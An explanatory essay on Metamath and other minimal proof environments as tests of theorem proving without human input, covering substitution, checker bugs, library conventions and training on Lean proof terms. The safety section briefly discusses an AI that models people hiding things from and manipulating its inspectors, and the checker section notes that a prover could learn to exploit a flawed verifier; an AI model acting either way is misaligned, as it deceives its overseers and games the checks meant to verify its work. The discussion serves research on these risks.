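# Minimal Proof Environments such as Metamath as Tests of Human-Free Theorem Proving

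## What a minimal proof environment is and what "human-free" could mean

A formal proof is written in an artificial language with an exact grammar, and every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program called a proof checker, or kernel, accepts or rejects the finished proof. Norman Megill's Metamath is one of the barest systems of this kind. Its checker applies a single rule, substitution, and anyone proving a theorem must supply every step. Machine-learning researchers have trained provers (programs that search for proofs) in Metamath since 2016. Because Metamath offers so little human-designed help, it looks like a place where a machine could learn mathematics by itself, though how far that is true depends on what "by itself" means.

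### Checkers, tactics and proof terms

Checking is the easy half of the business. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a Metamath checker that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in linear time, so that a proof twice as long takes about twice as long to check. Finding the proof is another matter, because the number of strings that might be proofs grows exponentially with their length. Most proof assistants, the programs in which people write formal proofs, therefore give a good deal of help with the finding. Lean is a proof assistant popular with mathematicians, and this is a complete Lean proof that 3 + 2 = 5 in the complex numbers:

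```
example : (3 : ℂ) + 2 = 5 := by ring
```

The statement comes before the `:=` sign, and the proof is the one word `ring`. `ring` is a tactic, a program that takes a goal (a statement still to prove) and either turns it into simpler goals or proves it. It rewrites both sides of an equation in a standard form, using the laws of addition and multiplication, and compares the results. As it does this, it builds a proof term, the complete expression that Lean's kernel checks as the proof and that the user never has to look at.

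The user has also left details out of the statement, labelling only the 3 as a complex number. Lean's elaborator infers that 2 and 5 are complex numbers too, and determines which of Lean's many additions the plus sign stands for. The kernel receives only the completed statement and the proof term. If a bug in `ring` produced a faulty term, the kernel would reject it, so programmers can make tactics as elaborate as they like without risking the correctness of any theorem.

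Lean's kernel even does some of the mathematics. For natural numbers, a user can replace `by ring` with `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. To check that 3 + 2 = 5, the kernel computes 3 + 2 and finds the same number on both sides. *Notes on Lean* calls reflexivity "an interface to definitional equality", meaning the equalities Lean settles by unfolding definitions and computing.

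Behind all this stands a library, a store of theorems that people have already proved and that any later proof may cite. Metamath has one as well. By the count of Metamath's maintainers its main library, set.mm, holds over 41,000 proofs, built up from the axioms of set theory. What Metamath leaves out is the layer between the user and the kernel. A minimal proof environment is a formal system of this sort, in which the prover supplies the checked steps itself, with little or no tactic layer or elaborator. (People who write Metamath proofs do use helper programs, and most of these work out substitutions by matching one expression against another. The checker does no matching. It receives the substitution, carries it out and compares the strings.)

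### Substitution, and a proof that 3 + 2 = 5

A Metamath theorem consists of an assertion and zero or more hypotheses, and it means that the hypotheses entail the assertion. Each of these is a string of symbols. Some symbols are constants, such as = and + and 5, and others are variables. To apply a theorem one replaces each variable by an expression, using the same expression wherever that variable occurs. Wang and Deng (2020), in *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*, define a proof step accordingly as a pair: a theorem *t* and a substitution φ for its variables. If *t* has hypotheses h₁, …, hₙ and assertion a, the step establishes that

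φ(h₁), …, φ(hₙ) entail φ(a).

A prover that works backward from a goal g looks for a theorem with assertion a and a substitution φ such that φ(a) is g, symbol for symbol. The theorem's substituted hypotheses, φ(h₁), …, φ(hₙ), then become the new goals. A branch of the proof ends at a hypothesis of the theorem being proved, or at an axiom, definition or earlier theorem that has no hypotheses.

One rule, substitution, is enough because Metamath keeps the ordinary rules of logic in the database instead of the checker. Modus ponens, by which P and "P implies Q" yield Q, is an axiom with two hypotheses, and a proof applies it by substitution, as it would any other axiom or theorem. To keep substitution sound, a variable can be replaced only by an expression of its own type, and some axioms require that the expressions substituted for certain variables share no variables.

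Now take the goal (3 + 2) = 5. Set.mm contains a theorem called eqtr4i, one of several that express the transitivity of equality:

- hypotheses: A = B and C = B
- assertion: A = C

Matching A = C against (3 + 2) = 5 forces A to be (3 + 2) and C to be 5. The variable B does not occur in the assertion, so the match leaves it open. In Metamath's *3p2e5* (2004), the library's entry for this theorem, B becomes (4 + 1), which leaves two new goals:

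- (3 + 2) = (4 + 1)
- 5 = (4 + 1)

The second of these is exactly the library's definition of 5, Metamath's *df-5* (1999). A definition has no hypotheses, so that branch is finished. The goal (3 + 2) = (4 + 1) takes longer. The proof applies eqtr4i again, with ((3 + 1) + 1) for B, and then a third time, with (3 + (1 + 1)) for B. What remains is to unfold the definitions of 2 and 4 and to appeal to the associativity of addition. Written forward, as the library prints it, the whole proof has eleven steps:

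| Step | Statement | Theorem applied | To steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 = (1 + 1) | df-2, definition of 2 | |
| 2 | (3 + 2) = (3 + (1 + 1)) | oveq2i, equals for equals on the right | 1 |
| 3 | 3 ∈ ℂ | 3cn, 3 is a complex number | |
| 4 | 1 ∈ ℂ | ax-1cn, 1 is a complex number | |
| 5 | ((3 + 1) + 1) = (3 + (1 + 1)) | addassi, associativity | 3, 4, 4 |
| 6 | (3 + 2) = ((3 + 1) + 1) | eqtr4i | 2, 5 |
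| 7 | 4 = (3 + 1) | df-4, definition of 4 | |
| 8 | (4 + 1) = ((3 + 1) + 1) | oveq1i, equals for equals on the left | 7 |
| 9 | (3 + 2) = (4 + 1) | eqtr4i | 6, 8 |
| 10 | 5 = (4 + 1) | df-5, definition of 5 | |
| 11 | (3 + 2) = 5 | eqtr4i | 9, 10 |

Even this version of the proof is abridged. The website hides the steps that build each substituted expression from the grammar and so show that (4 + 1), for instance, is well formed. The theorems in the third column also have proofs of their own, which go back to 18 axioms.

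*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020), the paper on GPT-f, OpenAI's prover for Metamath, uses a slightly simplified version of the same theorem as its worked example. It gives the second goal as (4 + 1) = 5 and closes it with the definition of 5. But the library states that definition as 5 = (4 + 1), and a checker that compares symbols will not accept one for the other. A proof that uses the textbook form of transitivity (A = B and B = C, hence A = C) therefore needs an extra step to reverse the definition. The library's proof that (2 + 1) = 3, Metamath's *2p1e3* (2015), consists of only this kind of reversal and the definition of 3. Using eqtr4i avoids the extra step because its second hypothesis is already reversed. Someone using `ring` in Lean would not notice which way the definition was stated.

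The goal does not determine the choice of (4 + 1) for B, and there are infinitely many other candidates. If B is 5, the new goals are the original one, (3 + 2) = 5, and the trivial 5 = 5. If B is (2 + 3), both goals are true, but the second is no easier than the original. If B is 7, both goals are false. The checker still accepts the step, because (3 + 2) = 7 and 5 = 7 would together entail (3 + 2) = 5, but neither goal can be proved.

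Polu and Sutskever write that the missing term "can hardly be discovered mechanically", and that a language model is attractive because it can generate one. That seems too strong for this theorem. A prover can leave B blank, turn to the goal 5 = B, and find that the definition of 5 fits if B is (4 + 1). But much else in a large library also fits a blank, and a long proof may need a term that no definition supplies. Metamath's maintainers write that they did not know in advance which theorem or substitutions to pick for a similar step in the proof of 2 + 2 = 4, and that they made intelligent guesses and then verified them.

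### Why anyone wants a human-free prover

The scientific reason for trying human-free proving comes from DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. It was given the rules but no human games, and it became stronger than the best existing programs. Polu and Sutskever compare theorem proving to Go, which they call "a miniature formal system". In both, a program can check success automatically and generate new training data from its own attempts. A prover that repeated AlphaZero's success would show that human proofs are convenient but not necessary for learning mathematics. It would also be interesting to see which lemmas the prover kept and whether human mathematicians use the same ones.

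The comparison with Go is loose in two ways. A Go player has at most 361 points on which to place a stone, while the B in eqtr4i can be any expression. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength, whereas a prover needs theorems of suitable difficulty that someone or something has to pose. In 2020 there was also a more practical motive, the scarcity of human-written formal proofs. Wang and Deng estimated that a computer science graduate student could take months to master a formal language and then days to formalize one page of a textbook.

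The other reason is safety. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged AI safety researchers to put more work into systems that have no model of what people want or how they judge. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people inspect the design. If the AI has learned what people approve of, the design may look good because it suits the inspectors, so their approval is weaker evidence that it is good than it would be otherwise. A good psychological model of people also makes it much easier to hide things from them and manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant give theorem proving as an example of a task independent of humans. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a similar approach called "STEM AI", which trains a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics and uses transparency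 tools to make sure that it is not reasoning about anything else. Hubinger notes that such a model cannot help to align other AIs, since its safety depends on not reasoning about humans. Kumar and Garrabrant likewise ask how an excellent theorem prover would lead to a better future.

Researchers disagree about whether a prover that starts out ignorant of people would stay that way. In a September 2021 conversation between two AI safety researchers, Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that a prover trained by a contest between a problem setter and a solver could far surpass humans without acquiring goals about the real world. Yudkowsky replied that people prove theorems with the same reasoning they use on stone tools and on one another, so skill at proofs might well generalize to tools and people. He allowed that a "shallow mind" trained by self-play might produce a machine-readable proof of something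 like the ABC conjecture in number theory. Much of the safety case for proofs does not depend on the prover's ignorance. Tegmark and Omohundro stress that people can validate proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them", and this holds even for a prover that knows a lot about human psychology. Ignorance would matter for what the checker does not cover, such as whether a formal statement drafted by the same AI means what its readers think it means.

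### Six routes of human input

Human knowledge can reach a prover by six routes, three of which run through the environment. The example (3 + 2) = 5 illustrates these three. The first is the rules and syntax. People chose the axioms of set theory by working backward from numbers that everyone already used to axioms that would yield them. The second is the interface, the set of moves that the environment offers against a goal. `ring` and ARITH_RULE, the latter from another proof assistant, HOL Light, each pack a human method of calculation into a single move. The third is the library. Somebody proved eqtr4i, judged it worth naming and stored it, and a prover that cites it benefits from that judgement even if it has never seen anyone use the theorem.

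The remaining three routes come in with the training. The first is training proofs, which show how people use the library. Polu and Sutskever extracted about three million proof steps from the roughly 38,000 theorems of set.mm and trained GPT-f to produce the step in the human proof for a given goal. A model trained this way does not have to discover that unfolding a definition often yields a good middle term, because its training data repeatedly shows people doing so. The second route is pretraining text, which the model is trained on before any formal proofs. For GPT-f this was either a large crawl of the web or a mixture of program code, mathematics papers and the question-and-answer site Math StackExchange. The last route is the choice of tasks and engineering, since someone decides which theorems the prover attempts, what counts as progress and how long it may search. Kumar and Garrabrant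 observe that even highly abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. Wang and Deng, for example, trained their theorem generator on human-written theorems because they expected its theorems to be more useful if they were more like human ones.

A minimal environment directly changes only one of the six, the interface. Without `ring`, the prover has to find its own intermediate terms, but the axioms, library, recorded proofs and web text stay the same. The knowledge inside a tactic can also return through the training data. Metamath has nothing like `ring` or ARITH_RULE, so Polu and Sutskever wrote a program that generates proofs of formulas such as 11 × 22 = 242 using the usual algorithms for addition and multiplication. They added these proofs to the training data to make sure the model could prove basic facts that tactics handle in other systems.

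A prover can also have the opposite combination, a full set of tactics but no human proofs to learn from. To test routes for human input other than the interface, researchers need different experiments, in which they withhold proofs or text. The strictest is axioms-only training, which gives the prover the axioms and rules but no human proofs, library or text. Even then, someone has written the axioms and chosen what the prover should try to prove.

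## What human choices remain in Metamath

A Metamath file contains finished proofs, with no scripts like Lean's `by ring` that generate a proof when run. Carneiro, Brown and Urban (2023), in *Automated Theorem Proving for Metamath*, describe its proofs as "complete and fully explicit proof objects" and consider them an attractive source of data because reading and validating them takes very little code. Any remaining human design must be in the checker's rules, the language or the library.

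### Checking a proof on the stack

The checker works through a proof in order and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile that changes only at the top. Each step either pushes a hypothesis onto the stack or applies a theorem. To apply a theorem with n hypotheses, the checker removes the top n items, compares them with the theorem's substituted hypotheses and pushes the substituted assertion. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah, 2026) illustrates this with mp2, which applies modus ponens twice. Its hypotheses are φ, ψ and φ → (ψ → χ), where the arrow means "implies", and its assertion is χ.

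| Step | Action | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | push ψ | ψ |
| 2 | push φ | ψ, φ |
| 3 | push φ → (ψ → χ) | ψ, φ, φ → (ψ → χ) |
| 4 | apply modus ponens | ψ, ψ → χ |
| 5 | apply modus ponens | χ |

At the end the stack holds exactly the assertion, so the checker accepts the proof. The table leaves out the syntax. In the full version, modus ponens takes four items from the stack: the formula P, the formula Q, a proof of P and a proof of P → Q. The first two are the substitution. Earlier steps built them from the grammar, so the checker doesn't need a parser. The steps that build formulas make up most of a stored proof.

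The stack also determines the order of steps. In mp2, ψ has to go on the stack first although the proof uses it last. Lindsay and colleagues found a more extreme case in prmunb, the theorem that there is no largest prime. The first step of its stored proof produces an expression that the proof first uses 47 steps later. People can rearrange a proof for reading while they edit it, but the editing software restores the stack order when it saves. Lindsay and colleagues speculate that a more readable order would also make better training data for neural provers.

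Metamath also restricts how variables can be substituted. Its axiom ax-5 is φ → ∀x φ, where ∀x means "for every x", and it is sound only if x does not occur in φ. Otherwise one could substitute x = y for φ and conclude that if x equals y, then everything equals y. The axiom therefore carries a disjointness condition, which requires that the expressions substituted for x and φ have no variable in common. The checker enforces this condition and also checks that the theorem being proved declares every pair of variables, one from each expression, to be disjoint. The conditions on an axiom therefore pass to the theorems that depend on it.

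### When two checkers disagree

Besides substitution, a checker has to enforce many small rules about labels, hypotheses and white space, which are set out in a book that each programmer has to interpret. *Codex wrote an MM verifier in Go pretty easily* (Goertzel, September 2025) reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written a Metamath checker in about an hour and that it seemed to pass the existing tests. Matthew House, a member of the Metamath mailing list, replied with a list of 18 faults. Many were trivial, but some would let the checker accept a short proof of any statement. For example, a proof could cite itself. House soon added that a proof could also cite a hypothesis of an unrelated theorem as if it were an established fact, and then discovered that mmverify.py, the Python checker Codex had started from, allowed this too. A prover trained against such a checker could learn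 to exploit the flaw and never produce a valid proof.

In *AI-written Metamath verifier take II*, Goertzel (2026) announced the next version, a checker written in Lean, along with Lean proofs that connect its behavior to a formal definition of a valid Metamath proof. Mario Carneiro wrote the original program and suggested, in *Metamath verifier in Lean 4*, keeping it minimal so that someone could verify it later. Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did much of the remaining work. Lean cannot determine whether the formal definition agrees with the Metamath book. Goertzel looked over the main theorems and thought they were probably fine.

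Metamath-exe, Megill's original program, and metamath-knife, a fast checker written in Rust, interpret the specification differently, so the new checker has a separate mode to match each. Goertzel writes only that they "differ conservatively" and does not say what the difference is or name any proof it affects. In logic, a conservative change makes no new theorems provable in the old language, so the difference is probably harmless.

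An older, better-documented disagreement concerns variables that occur in a proof but not in the theorem's statement. McCants (2019), in *The distinctness of dummy variables*, asked where the specification covers them. Megill replied that whoever writes the proof must declare the necessary ones disjoint, and that one checker, Hmm, treats them as disjoint without a declaration. A file that passes Hmm can therefore fail in other checkers, but Carneiro pointed out that the missing declarations are easy to add. Carneiro explained in *Verifying Disjoint Variable Restrictions* (2020) that assuming them is always safe and doesn't affect anyone who later uses the theorem, so the choice of checker changes which files are accepted but not which theorems have proofs.

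### One theorem that stands for two

People also selected the axioms. Metamath's maintainers count 20 axioms and 2 rules in their logic and set theory. The rules, modus ponens and generalization, are both entries in the database. The three axioms for "implies" and "not" come from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. For set theory, the maintainers generally picked the shortest of several equivalent formulations, so their axioms of infinity and choice are slightly unconventional.

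Four of the 20, ax-10 to ax-13, are there because of a peculiarity of Metamath's language. Consider the theorem ax6e:

∃x x = y

Here ∃x means "for some x". In ordinary first-order logic x and y would be two particular variables, but in Metamath they are placeholders for variables, and a user can fill both with the same one. Filling them with different variables u and v gives ∃u u = v (something equals v), and filling both with u gives ∃u u = u (something equals itself). Both are true, and a single Metamath theorem covers both. Metamath's users call this bundling. A theorem with three unrestricted placeholders can bundle up to five ordinary theorems, since there are five ways to choose which of the three coincide. A disjointness condition on x and y would restrict ax6e to the case where the variables are different.

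An ordinary theorem of first-order logic, with distinct variables and no placeholders for whole formulas, has a proof that avoids ax-10 to ax-13. Metamath needs these axioms so that the more general statements its syntax allows also have direct proofs. Another designer could have ruled such statements out, and in Metamath Zero, a successor language, Carneiro did. Carneiro (2019), in *Metamath Zero*, presented it as a mixture of Metamath, a related system called Ghilbert, and Lean. Metamath Zero does not allow bundling, so the program that translates set.mm into it splits ax6e in two:

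- ax6e: ∃x x = y
- ax6e_b: ∃x x = x

Metamath Zero also stores formulas as trees, whereas Metamath stores them as strings. Although both languages are very small, they differ in what a formula is and what counts as one theorem, so a prover would have different training examples in each.

An environment with a small checker doesn't have to be bare. Leach-Krouse explains in *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) that a program producing proofs for Metamath Zero may use tactics or outside solvers, much as in Lean. The small checker, which gets through all of set.mm in less than 200 milliseconds, verifies only the finished proof, so examining the checker alone doesn't show how much help the prover had.

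### Definitions that the checker takes on trust

Metamath's checker treats every definition as another axiom. A separate program, mmj2, tests whether definitions are sound, which means roughly that they abbreviate without adding new facts. According to the *conventions* page of Metamath Proof Explorer, the website that publishes set.mm, this test works for all but four definitions, which people had to justify by hand.

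One of these four, df-cleq, extends the equals sign from sets to classes, which are collections that may be too large to be sets. The obvious definition would have the axiom of extensionality (sets with the same members are equal) as a special case, so it would in effect be an axiom. The checker would have accepted that version, but the maintainers added a hypothesis that requires anyone using the definition to cite extensionality explicitly.

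Metamath Proof Explorer's *Most Recent Proofs* lists ax-flt, a joke axiom that "Prof. Loof Lirpa" contributed on April 1, 2025. It adds Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom, with a promise to try formalizing the proof "after my coffee break". The next entry uses it to prove that the cube root and all higher roots of 2 are irrational. Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but the checker would have treated a false axiom in the same way.

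Carneiro designed Metamath Zero partly because of this dependence on outside judgement. The language includes definitions in its logic, and its documentation describes the aim as "Metamath without the verification gaps". According to the same documentation, people still have to read the definitions and the final theorems to check that they mean what they should.

Definitions also fix the vocabulary. Carneiro and colleagues count more than 1,200 constructors in set.mm, which are ways to build a formula or term from parts, such as "and", equality or the set of all x that satisfy a formula. The maintainers add new ones reluctantly, because every definition needs its own theorems and extra steps to unfold it. For example, set.mm has no symbol for the hyperbolic sine, so theorems about it have to use sin(iA)/i. A prover that learns from set.mm therefore starts from people's judgments about which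 concepts are worth naming.

### How the form of a theorem shortens later proofs

The proof of 3 + 2 = 5 used addassi, the associative law for addition. Set.mm actually contains this law in three forms:

- **addassi**: the hypotheses are A ∈ ℂ, B ∈ ℂ and C ∈ ℂ, and the assertion is ((A + B) + C) = (A + (B + C)).
- **addass**: there are no hypotheses, and the assertion is that if A, B and C are all in ℂ, then ((A + B) + C) = (A + (B + C)).
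- **addassd**: the hypotheses are φ → A ∈ ℂ, φ → B ∈ ℂ and φ → C ∈ ℂ, and the assertion is φ → ((A + B) + C) = (A + (B + C)).

Logically, one version of the associative law for addition would be enough. For 3 + 2 = 5, addassi is the most convenient because 3 and 1 are complex numbers unconditionally. Using addass would take another step to combine the law with the facts that 3 and 1 are in ℂ.

Now suppose a proof is about a triangle, and φ is the statement that A, B and C are its sides. The prover can show that φ implies A ∈ ℂ, but not A ∈ ℂ outright, so addassi does not apply. Using addass takes two steps, one for the law and one to connect it to φ, while addassd takes only one. The result of addassd also begins with φ →, so the prover can use it directly in the next theorem that takes hypotheses of this form. A long calculation may rearrange sums dozens of times, and addassd saves a step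 each time.

The third form is an example of deduction form. The assertion is an implication with φ in front, and so is each hypothesis, except for any that merely define an abbreviation. According to Metamath Proof Explorer's *Deduction Form and Natural Deduction*, Carneiro was the first to recognize its power in Metamath. The φ stands for the assumptions that a mathematician keeps in mind during an argument. Textbooks handle these with the deduction theorem, which turns a proof of B from A into a proof of "A implies B". It works on whole proofs from the outside, but Metamath's users want every proof to go directly back to the axioms, and deduction form gets the same result by substitution alone.

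Older theorems about complex numbers in the library were mostly in the first form, which could be awkward when someone later needed a theorem's hypotheses as conditions in front of its assertion. If the theorem came at the end of a chain of 100 in this form, they had to either restate and reprove all 100 or convert the last one with a device called the weak deduction theorem. The device appeared in 232 proofs in 2013 and in 85 by August 2018, because contributors had switched to Carneiro's method. A prover trained on the 2013 library would therefore have learned a different style of proof from one trained on the 2018 library.

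Contributors also chose how set.mm handles equivalences. A theorem often establishes that two statements are equivalent (φ ↔ ψ), but modus ponens needs an implication. In Lean, contributors usually store the one-way implication next to the equivalence. Set.mm instead stores extra versions of the rules that use implications, such as mpbi, which infers ψ from φ and φ ↔ ψ in a single step. The maintainers prefer this because the number of duplicates depends only on the size of the section on basic logic, not on how many equivalences later sections prove.

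### Order, labels and comments

A proof may cite only what comes before it in the file, so the order of theorems determines which results each proof can use. The maintainers also deliberately restrict the use of some earlier results. Step 4 of the proof of 3 + 2 = 5 cites ax-1cn, the axiom that 1 is a complex number. Set.mm first proves this from set theory as the theorem ax1cn, then restates it as an axiom. Later proofs are supposed to cite the axiom so that they do not depend on any particular construction of the complex numbers. For the same reason, contributors must not use the fact that the empty set is not a complex number, even where it would be useful.

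Contributors prefer a longer proof to a shorter one if it uses fewer or weaker axioms. For instance, they proved the Schröder–Bernstein theorem without the axiom of choice. They also include hypotheses that some theorems do not need. In set.mm's construction, A < B implies B ≠ A whatever A and B are, but the theorem ltnei requires both to be real numbers. The maintainers say that this makes the intended use clear and keeps proofs from depending on incidental details of the construction, and that it is ultimately "a matter of consensus". A prover trained to imitate these proofs therefore also learns the contributors' preferences.

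The labels carry information too. Contributors choose them to be "easy-to-remember hints" about a theorem's content, according to Metamath Proof Explorer's *conventions labels*. In eqtr4i, "eq" stands for equality, "tr" for transitivity and "i" for the form with plain hypotheses. But a final "d" follows two incompatible conventions, one in mpd and another in a1d, as one contributor noted in *Suffix d for theorems not in "deduction form"* (2021). Most theorems also have an English comment. The entry for dvaddbr begins "The sum rule for derivatives at a point", which a language model trained on calculus textbooks would recognize. The checker does not use the comments, and it would accept meaningless labels as long as each was unique.

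### What moved from the tactics to the library

The case for seeing Metamath as free of human design rests on its openness. Moving from one proof step to the next involves only substitution and comparison, with no hidden state for a prover to track. A Metamath proof names every theorem it uses and gives the substitution in full, whereas someone who sees only `ring` in a Lean proof cannot tell what the tactic did. In principle, anyone can expand the citations until only axioms and rules remain. This is valuable for an experiment because the researcher can know exactly what the environment supplied.

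Theorems in set.mm do much of what tactics do in other systems. For example, the theorem jca yields φ → (ψ ∧ χ) from φ → ψ and φ → χ, where ∧ means "and". A prover working backward can use it to split a goal into two, as the tactic `constructor` does in Lean. Metamath Proof Explorer has a table that lists the recommended theorem for each standard rule of natural deduction, a style of logic modeled on ordinary mathematical argument.

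Logical knowledge can also move from the library into a program, as an example from Carneiro and colleagues shows. They translated set.mm for automated theorem provers, which are programs with general methods of logic built in. The theorem sylan9eq derives (φ ∧ ψ) → A = C from the hypotheses φ → A = B and ψ → B = C, and its proof in set.mm cites two earlier theorems, syl2an and eqtr. In one translation, "and", "implies" and equality were unexplained symbols, and a prover needed both theorems as premises. In another, these symbols had their usual meaning, and the prover needed neither theorem. People had supplied the same logical knowledge in both cases, whether as theorems or as code.

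Listing these layers does not show how much each one helps a prover. The labels might greatly help a model that has read a lot of English but be useless to one that knows no language. Deduction form might be indispensable, or a good prover might easily manage without it. Carneiro and colleagues found that the best automated provers, between them, could prove 68% of the theorems in set.mm when given the earlier theorems that the human proof cites. So once someone has stated and selected the right lemmas, a machine can often complete the proof. But the figure does not separate the value of having those lemmas in the library from the value of knowing which to use. To separate such effects, a researcher would have to train the same prover with and without a given layer, for example with random labels, or with every use of addassd replaced by a longer route through addass. Some researchers have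 removed the whole library, so that the prover has to build its own from the axioms.

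## Raw proof terms in Lean and Rocq

A prover can also avoid tactics within Lean by writing the proof term directly. This is also possible in Rocq, a proof assistant called Coq until 2025 and based on a similar type theory. In both systems a statement is a type, and a proof is a term of that type. A proof of "P implies Q", for example, is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q.

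Few people write long proofs as raw terms, because the terms are "lengthy and unwieldy for all but the simplest propositions" (*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, 2026). Tactics let them build the term gradually. *LeanTree* (2025) describes how `by` creates a hole of the required type and each tactic fills a hole with a piece of the term, which may contain further holes. The proof is complete when no holes remain.

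### One theorem in three forms

Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, use a small theorem to explain terms: if two integers are different, their difference is not zero. Adapted to the current version of Lean, it looks like this with tactics:

```
example : ∀ a b : Int, a ≠ b → a - b ≠ 0 := by
  intro a b h hab
  apply h
  exact Int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab
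```

Lean defines a ≠ b as "a = b implies False". After the first line, h is therefore a function from proofs of a = b to proofs of False, hab is a proof that a - b = 0, and the goal is False. `apply h` changes the goal to a = b, and a library theorem finishes the job. Someone who prefers terms would write the same argument as a function:

```
fun a b h hab => h (Int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab)
```

The kernel gets neither of these. It gets this:

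```
fun (a : Int) (b : Int) (h : @Ne.{1} Int a b)
    (hab : @Eq.{1} Int
      (@HSub.hSub.{0, 0, 0} Int Int Int
        (@instHSub.{0} Int Int.instSubInt) a b)
      (@OfNat.ofNat.{0} Int 0 (@instOfNat 0))) =>
  h (@Int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero a b hab)
```

Counting names and numerals, and ignoring keywords and punctuation, the script has 10 symbols, the handwritten term 7 and the kernel term 31. The kernel term also has seven universe levels, the numbers in curly brackets, which sort types into a hierarchy so that no type can contain itself. (Rocq users can see terms in this form with the command `Set Printing All`.)

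### What the elaborator added

The elaborator supplied 24 of the 31 symbols. Two of them are the implicit arguments of `Int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero`, the integers `a` and `b`, which Lean infers from `hab`. The other 22 make up the types of the four variables, which Lean took from the statement.

The type of `hab` alone uses 16 symbols to express a - b = 0, mostly because of type classes. A type class describes structure that many types can have, such as a subtraction operation, and an instance records that a particular type has it. To interpret the minus sign, the elaborator searches for instances and finds `Int.instSubInt`, which supplies subtraction for integers. It needs another instance to interpret the numeral 0 as an integer.

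The elaborator also adds coercions, though this theorem has none. If n were a natural number, a person could still write a - n, and the elaborator would wrap n in `Nat.cast`, which converts it to an integer.

Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, contains a lot of this hidden material. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) models the library as a network in which each theorem or definition links to whatever it uses, and reports that the search for instances created 74.2% of the links. It attributes these to the type system rather than to mathematical logic. That division seems too neat to me to rely on much, because an instance may record a mathematical fact that somebody had to prove, such as that the integers form a ring.

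A proof in term style is therefore not necessarily a raw proof term. A model that wrote the 7-symbol version would still rely on the elaborator to fill in the rest, so it would be working in a minimal environment only if it wrote all 31 symbols itself.

### What the kernel and the library still supply

Even the 31-symbol term leaves out steps that a Metamath proof would have to include. The term applies h as a function, although h has type a ≠ b, and the kernel unfolds the definition of ≠ to type-check the application. A Metamath proof would cite the definition instead.

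How much the kernel can check by computation alone depends on how people wrote the definitions. Lean defines addition of natural numbers by recursion on the second number, so the kernel can reduce a + 0 to a, and `rfl` proves a + 0 = a. Proving 0 + a = a needs induction. Rocq's standard library uses recursion on the first number, so there a + 0 = a is the equation that needs induction. Definitions can also change which statements are true. The example theorem would be false for natural numbers instead of integers, because Lean defines 3 - 5 to be 0 for natural numbers.

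Mathlib's classes also reflect human judgement. Its contributors decided which structures should have a class and stated lemmas for every type with that structure. A term that applies such a lemma to the integers must include an instance, but the prover that writes the term benefits from an abstraction someone else found.

People also chose the type theory. In *Formalizing the Real Numbers in Homotopy Type Theory with Cubical Agda*, Brough (2026) uses a definition that introduces the real numbers, a relation of closeness between them, and the equality of arbitrarily close numbers together. Cubical Agda, a variant of the proof assistant Agda, accepts definitions of this kind, but standard Rocq does not. Gilbert had earlier formalized the same construction in an experimental branch of Rocq, but had to postulate part of the definition.

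### Training on terms

Every tactic proof produces a proof term, and researchers can train a model on these terms even if the model will write tactics. Han and colleagues did this for Lean 3, an earlier version of Lean, with a method called PACT (proof artifact co-training). They wanted more data because Lean's libraries gave them only about 128,000 examples of a goal paired with the tactic a human used on it. A large language model soon memorizes so few examples instead of learning anything general.

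Their program goes through each proof term and stops at every subterm. In the integer example, it could cut out `Int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab` and leave a hole. Lean can then report that the hole needs a proof of a = b and list the available hypotheses. From such records the program makes examples for nine tasks:

| Task | Model receives | Model produces | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next lemma | goal and hypotheses | first lemma the subterm applies | 2.5 million |
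| Proof term | goal and hypotheses | the subterm | 2.9 million |
| Skip-proof | whole term with a hole | the missing subterm | 1.7 million |
| Type prediction | whole term with a hole | type of the missing subterm | 1.7 million |
| Goal elaboration | goal and hypotheses | the same, fully explicit | 346,000 |
| Term elaboration | a proof term | the same, fully explicit | 1.0 million |
| Premise classification | goal and one library theorem | whether the subterm uses it | 9.3 million |
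| Hypothesis classification | goal and hypotheses | hypotheses the subterm uses | 2.0 million |
| Theorem naming | a statement | its name in the library | 32,000 |

Together these come to more than 21 million examples, about 170 times the number of human tactic steps. The next-lemma task is close to what GPT-f learned in Metamath. Han and colleagues trained a model with 837 million parameters on different mixtures and tested it on 3,071 theorems whose proofs they had held out:

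| Training data | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Human tactic steps only | 32.2% |
| Tactic steps, next lemma, proof term | 40.0% |
| Tactic steps and the other seven tasks | 46.0% |
| Tactic steps and all nine tasks | 48.4% |

Surprisingly, the two tasks most like proving helped less than the other seven. The seven also provided about three times as many examples, so the difference may be due more to quantity than to content. Han and colleagues suggest that the extra tasks mainly delay overfitting while still teaching the model something useful. Trained on tactic steps alone, the model did best after about 1 billion tokens (word fragments), but with all nine extra tasks it kept improving until 71 billion. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, brought the tactics-only model to just 33.6%, so the proof terms evidently did more than limit overfitting.

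The model's training data also included web pages, code and mathematics papers. Han and colleagues found the names of 595 test theorems in this text, in some cases with a proof. Leaving out these theorems and 160 others whose names were too generic to check lowered the best result only to 47.4%. The model proved 37.1% of 2,807 theorems that contributors added to mathlib after the data was collected.

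All of these figures are for a model that writes tactics, so they do not measure how often it could write a correct term. The data would have been awkward to use for that, because the printed terms omit deeply nested parts and Lean cannot always read them back. The results also do not carry over to GPT-f's later trials in Lean on olympiad problems, which are a different kind of test.

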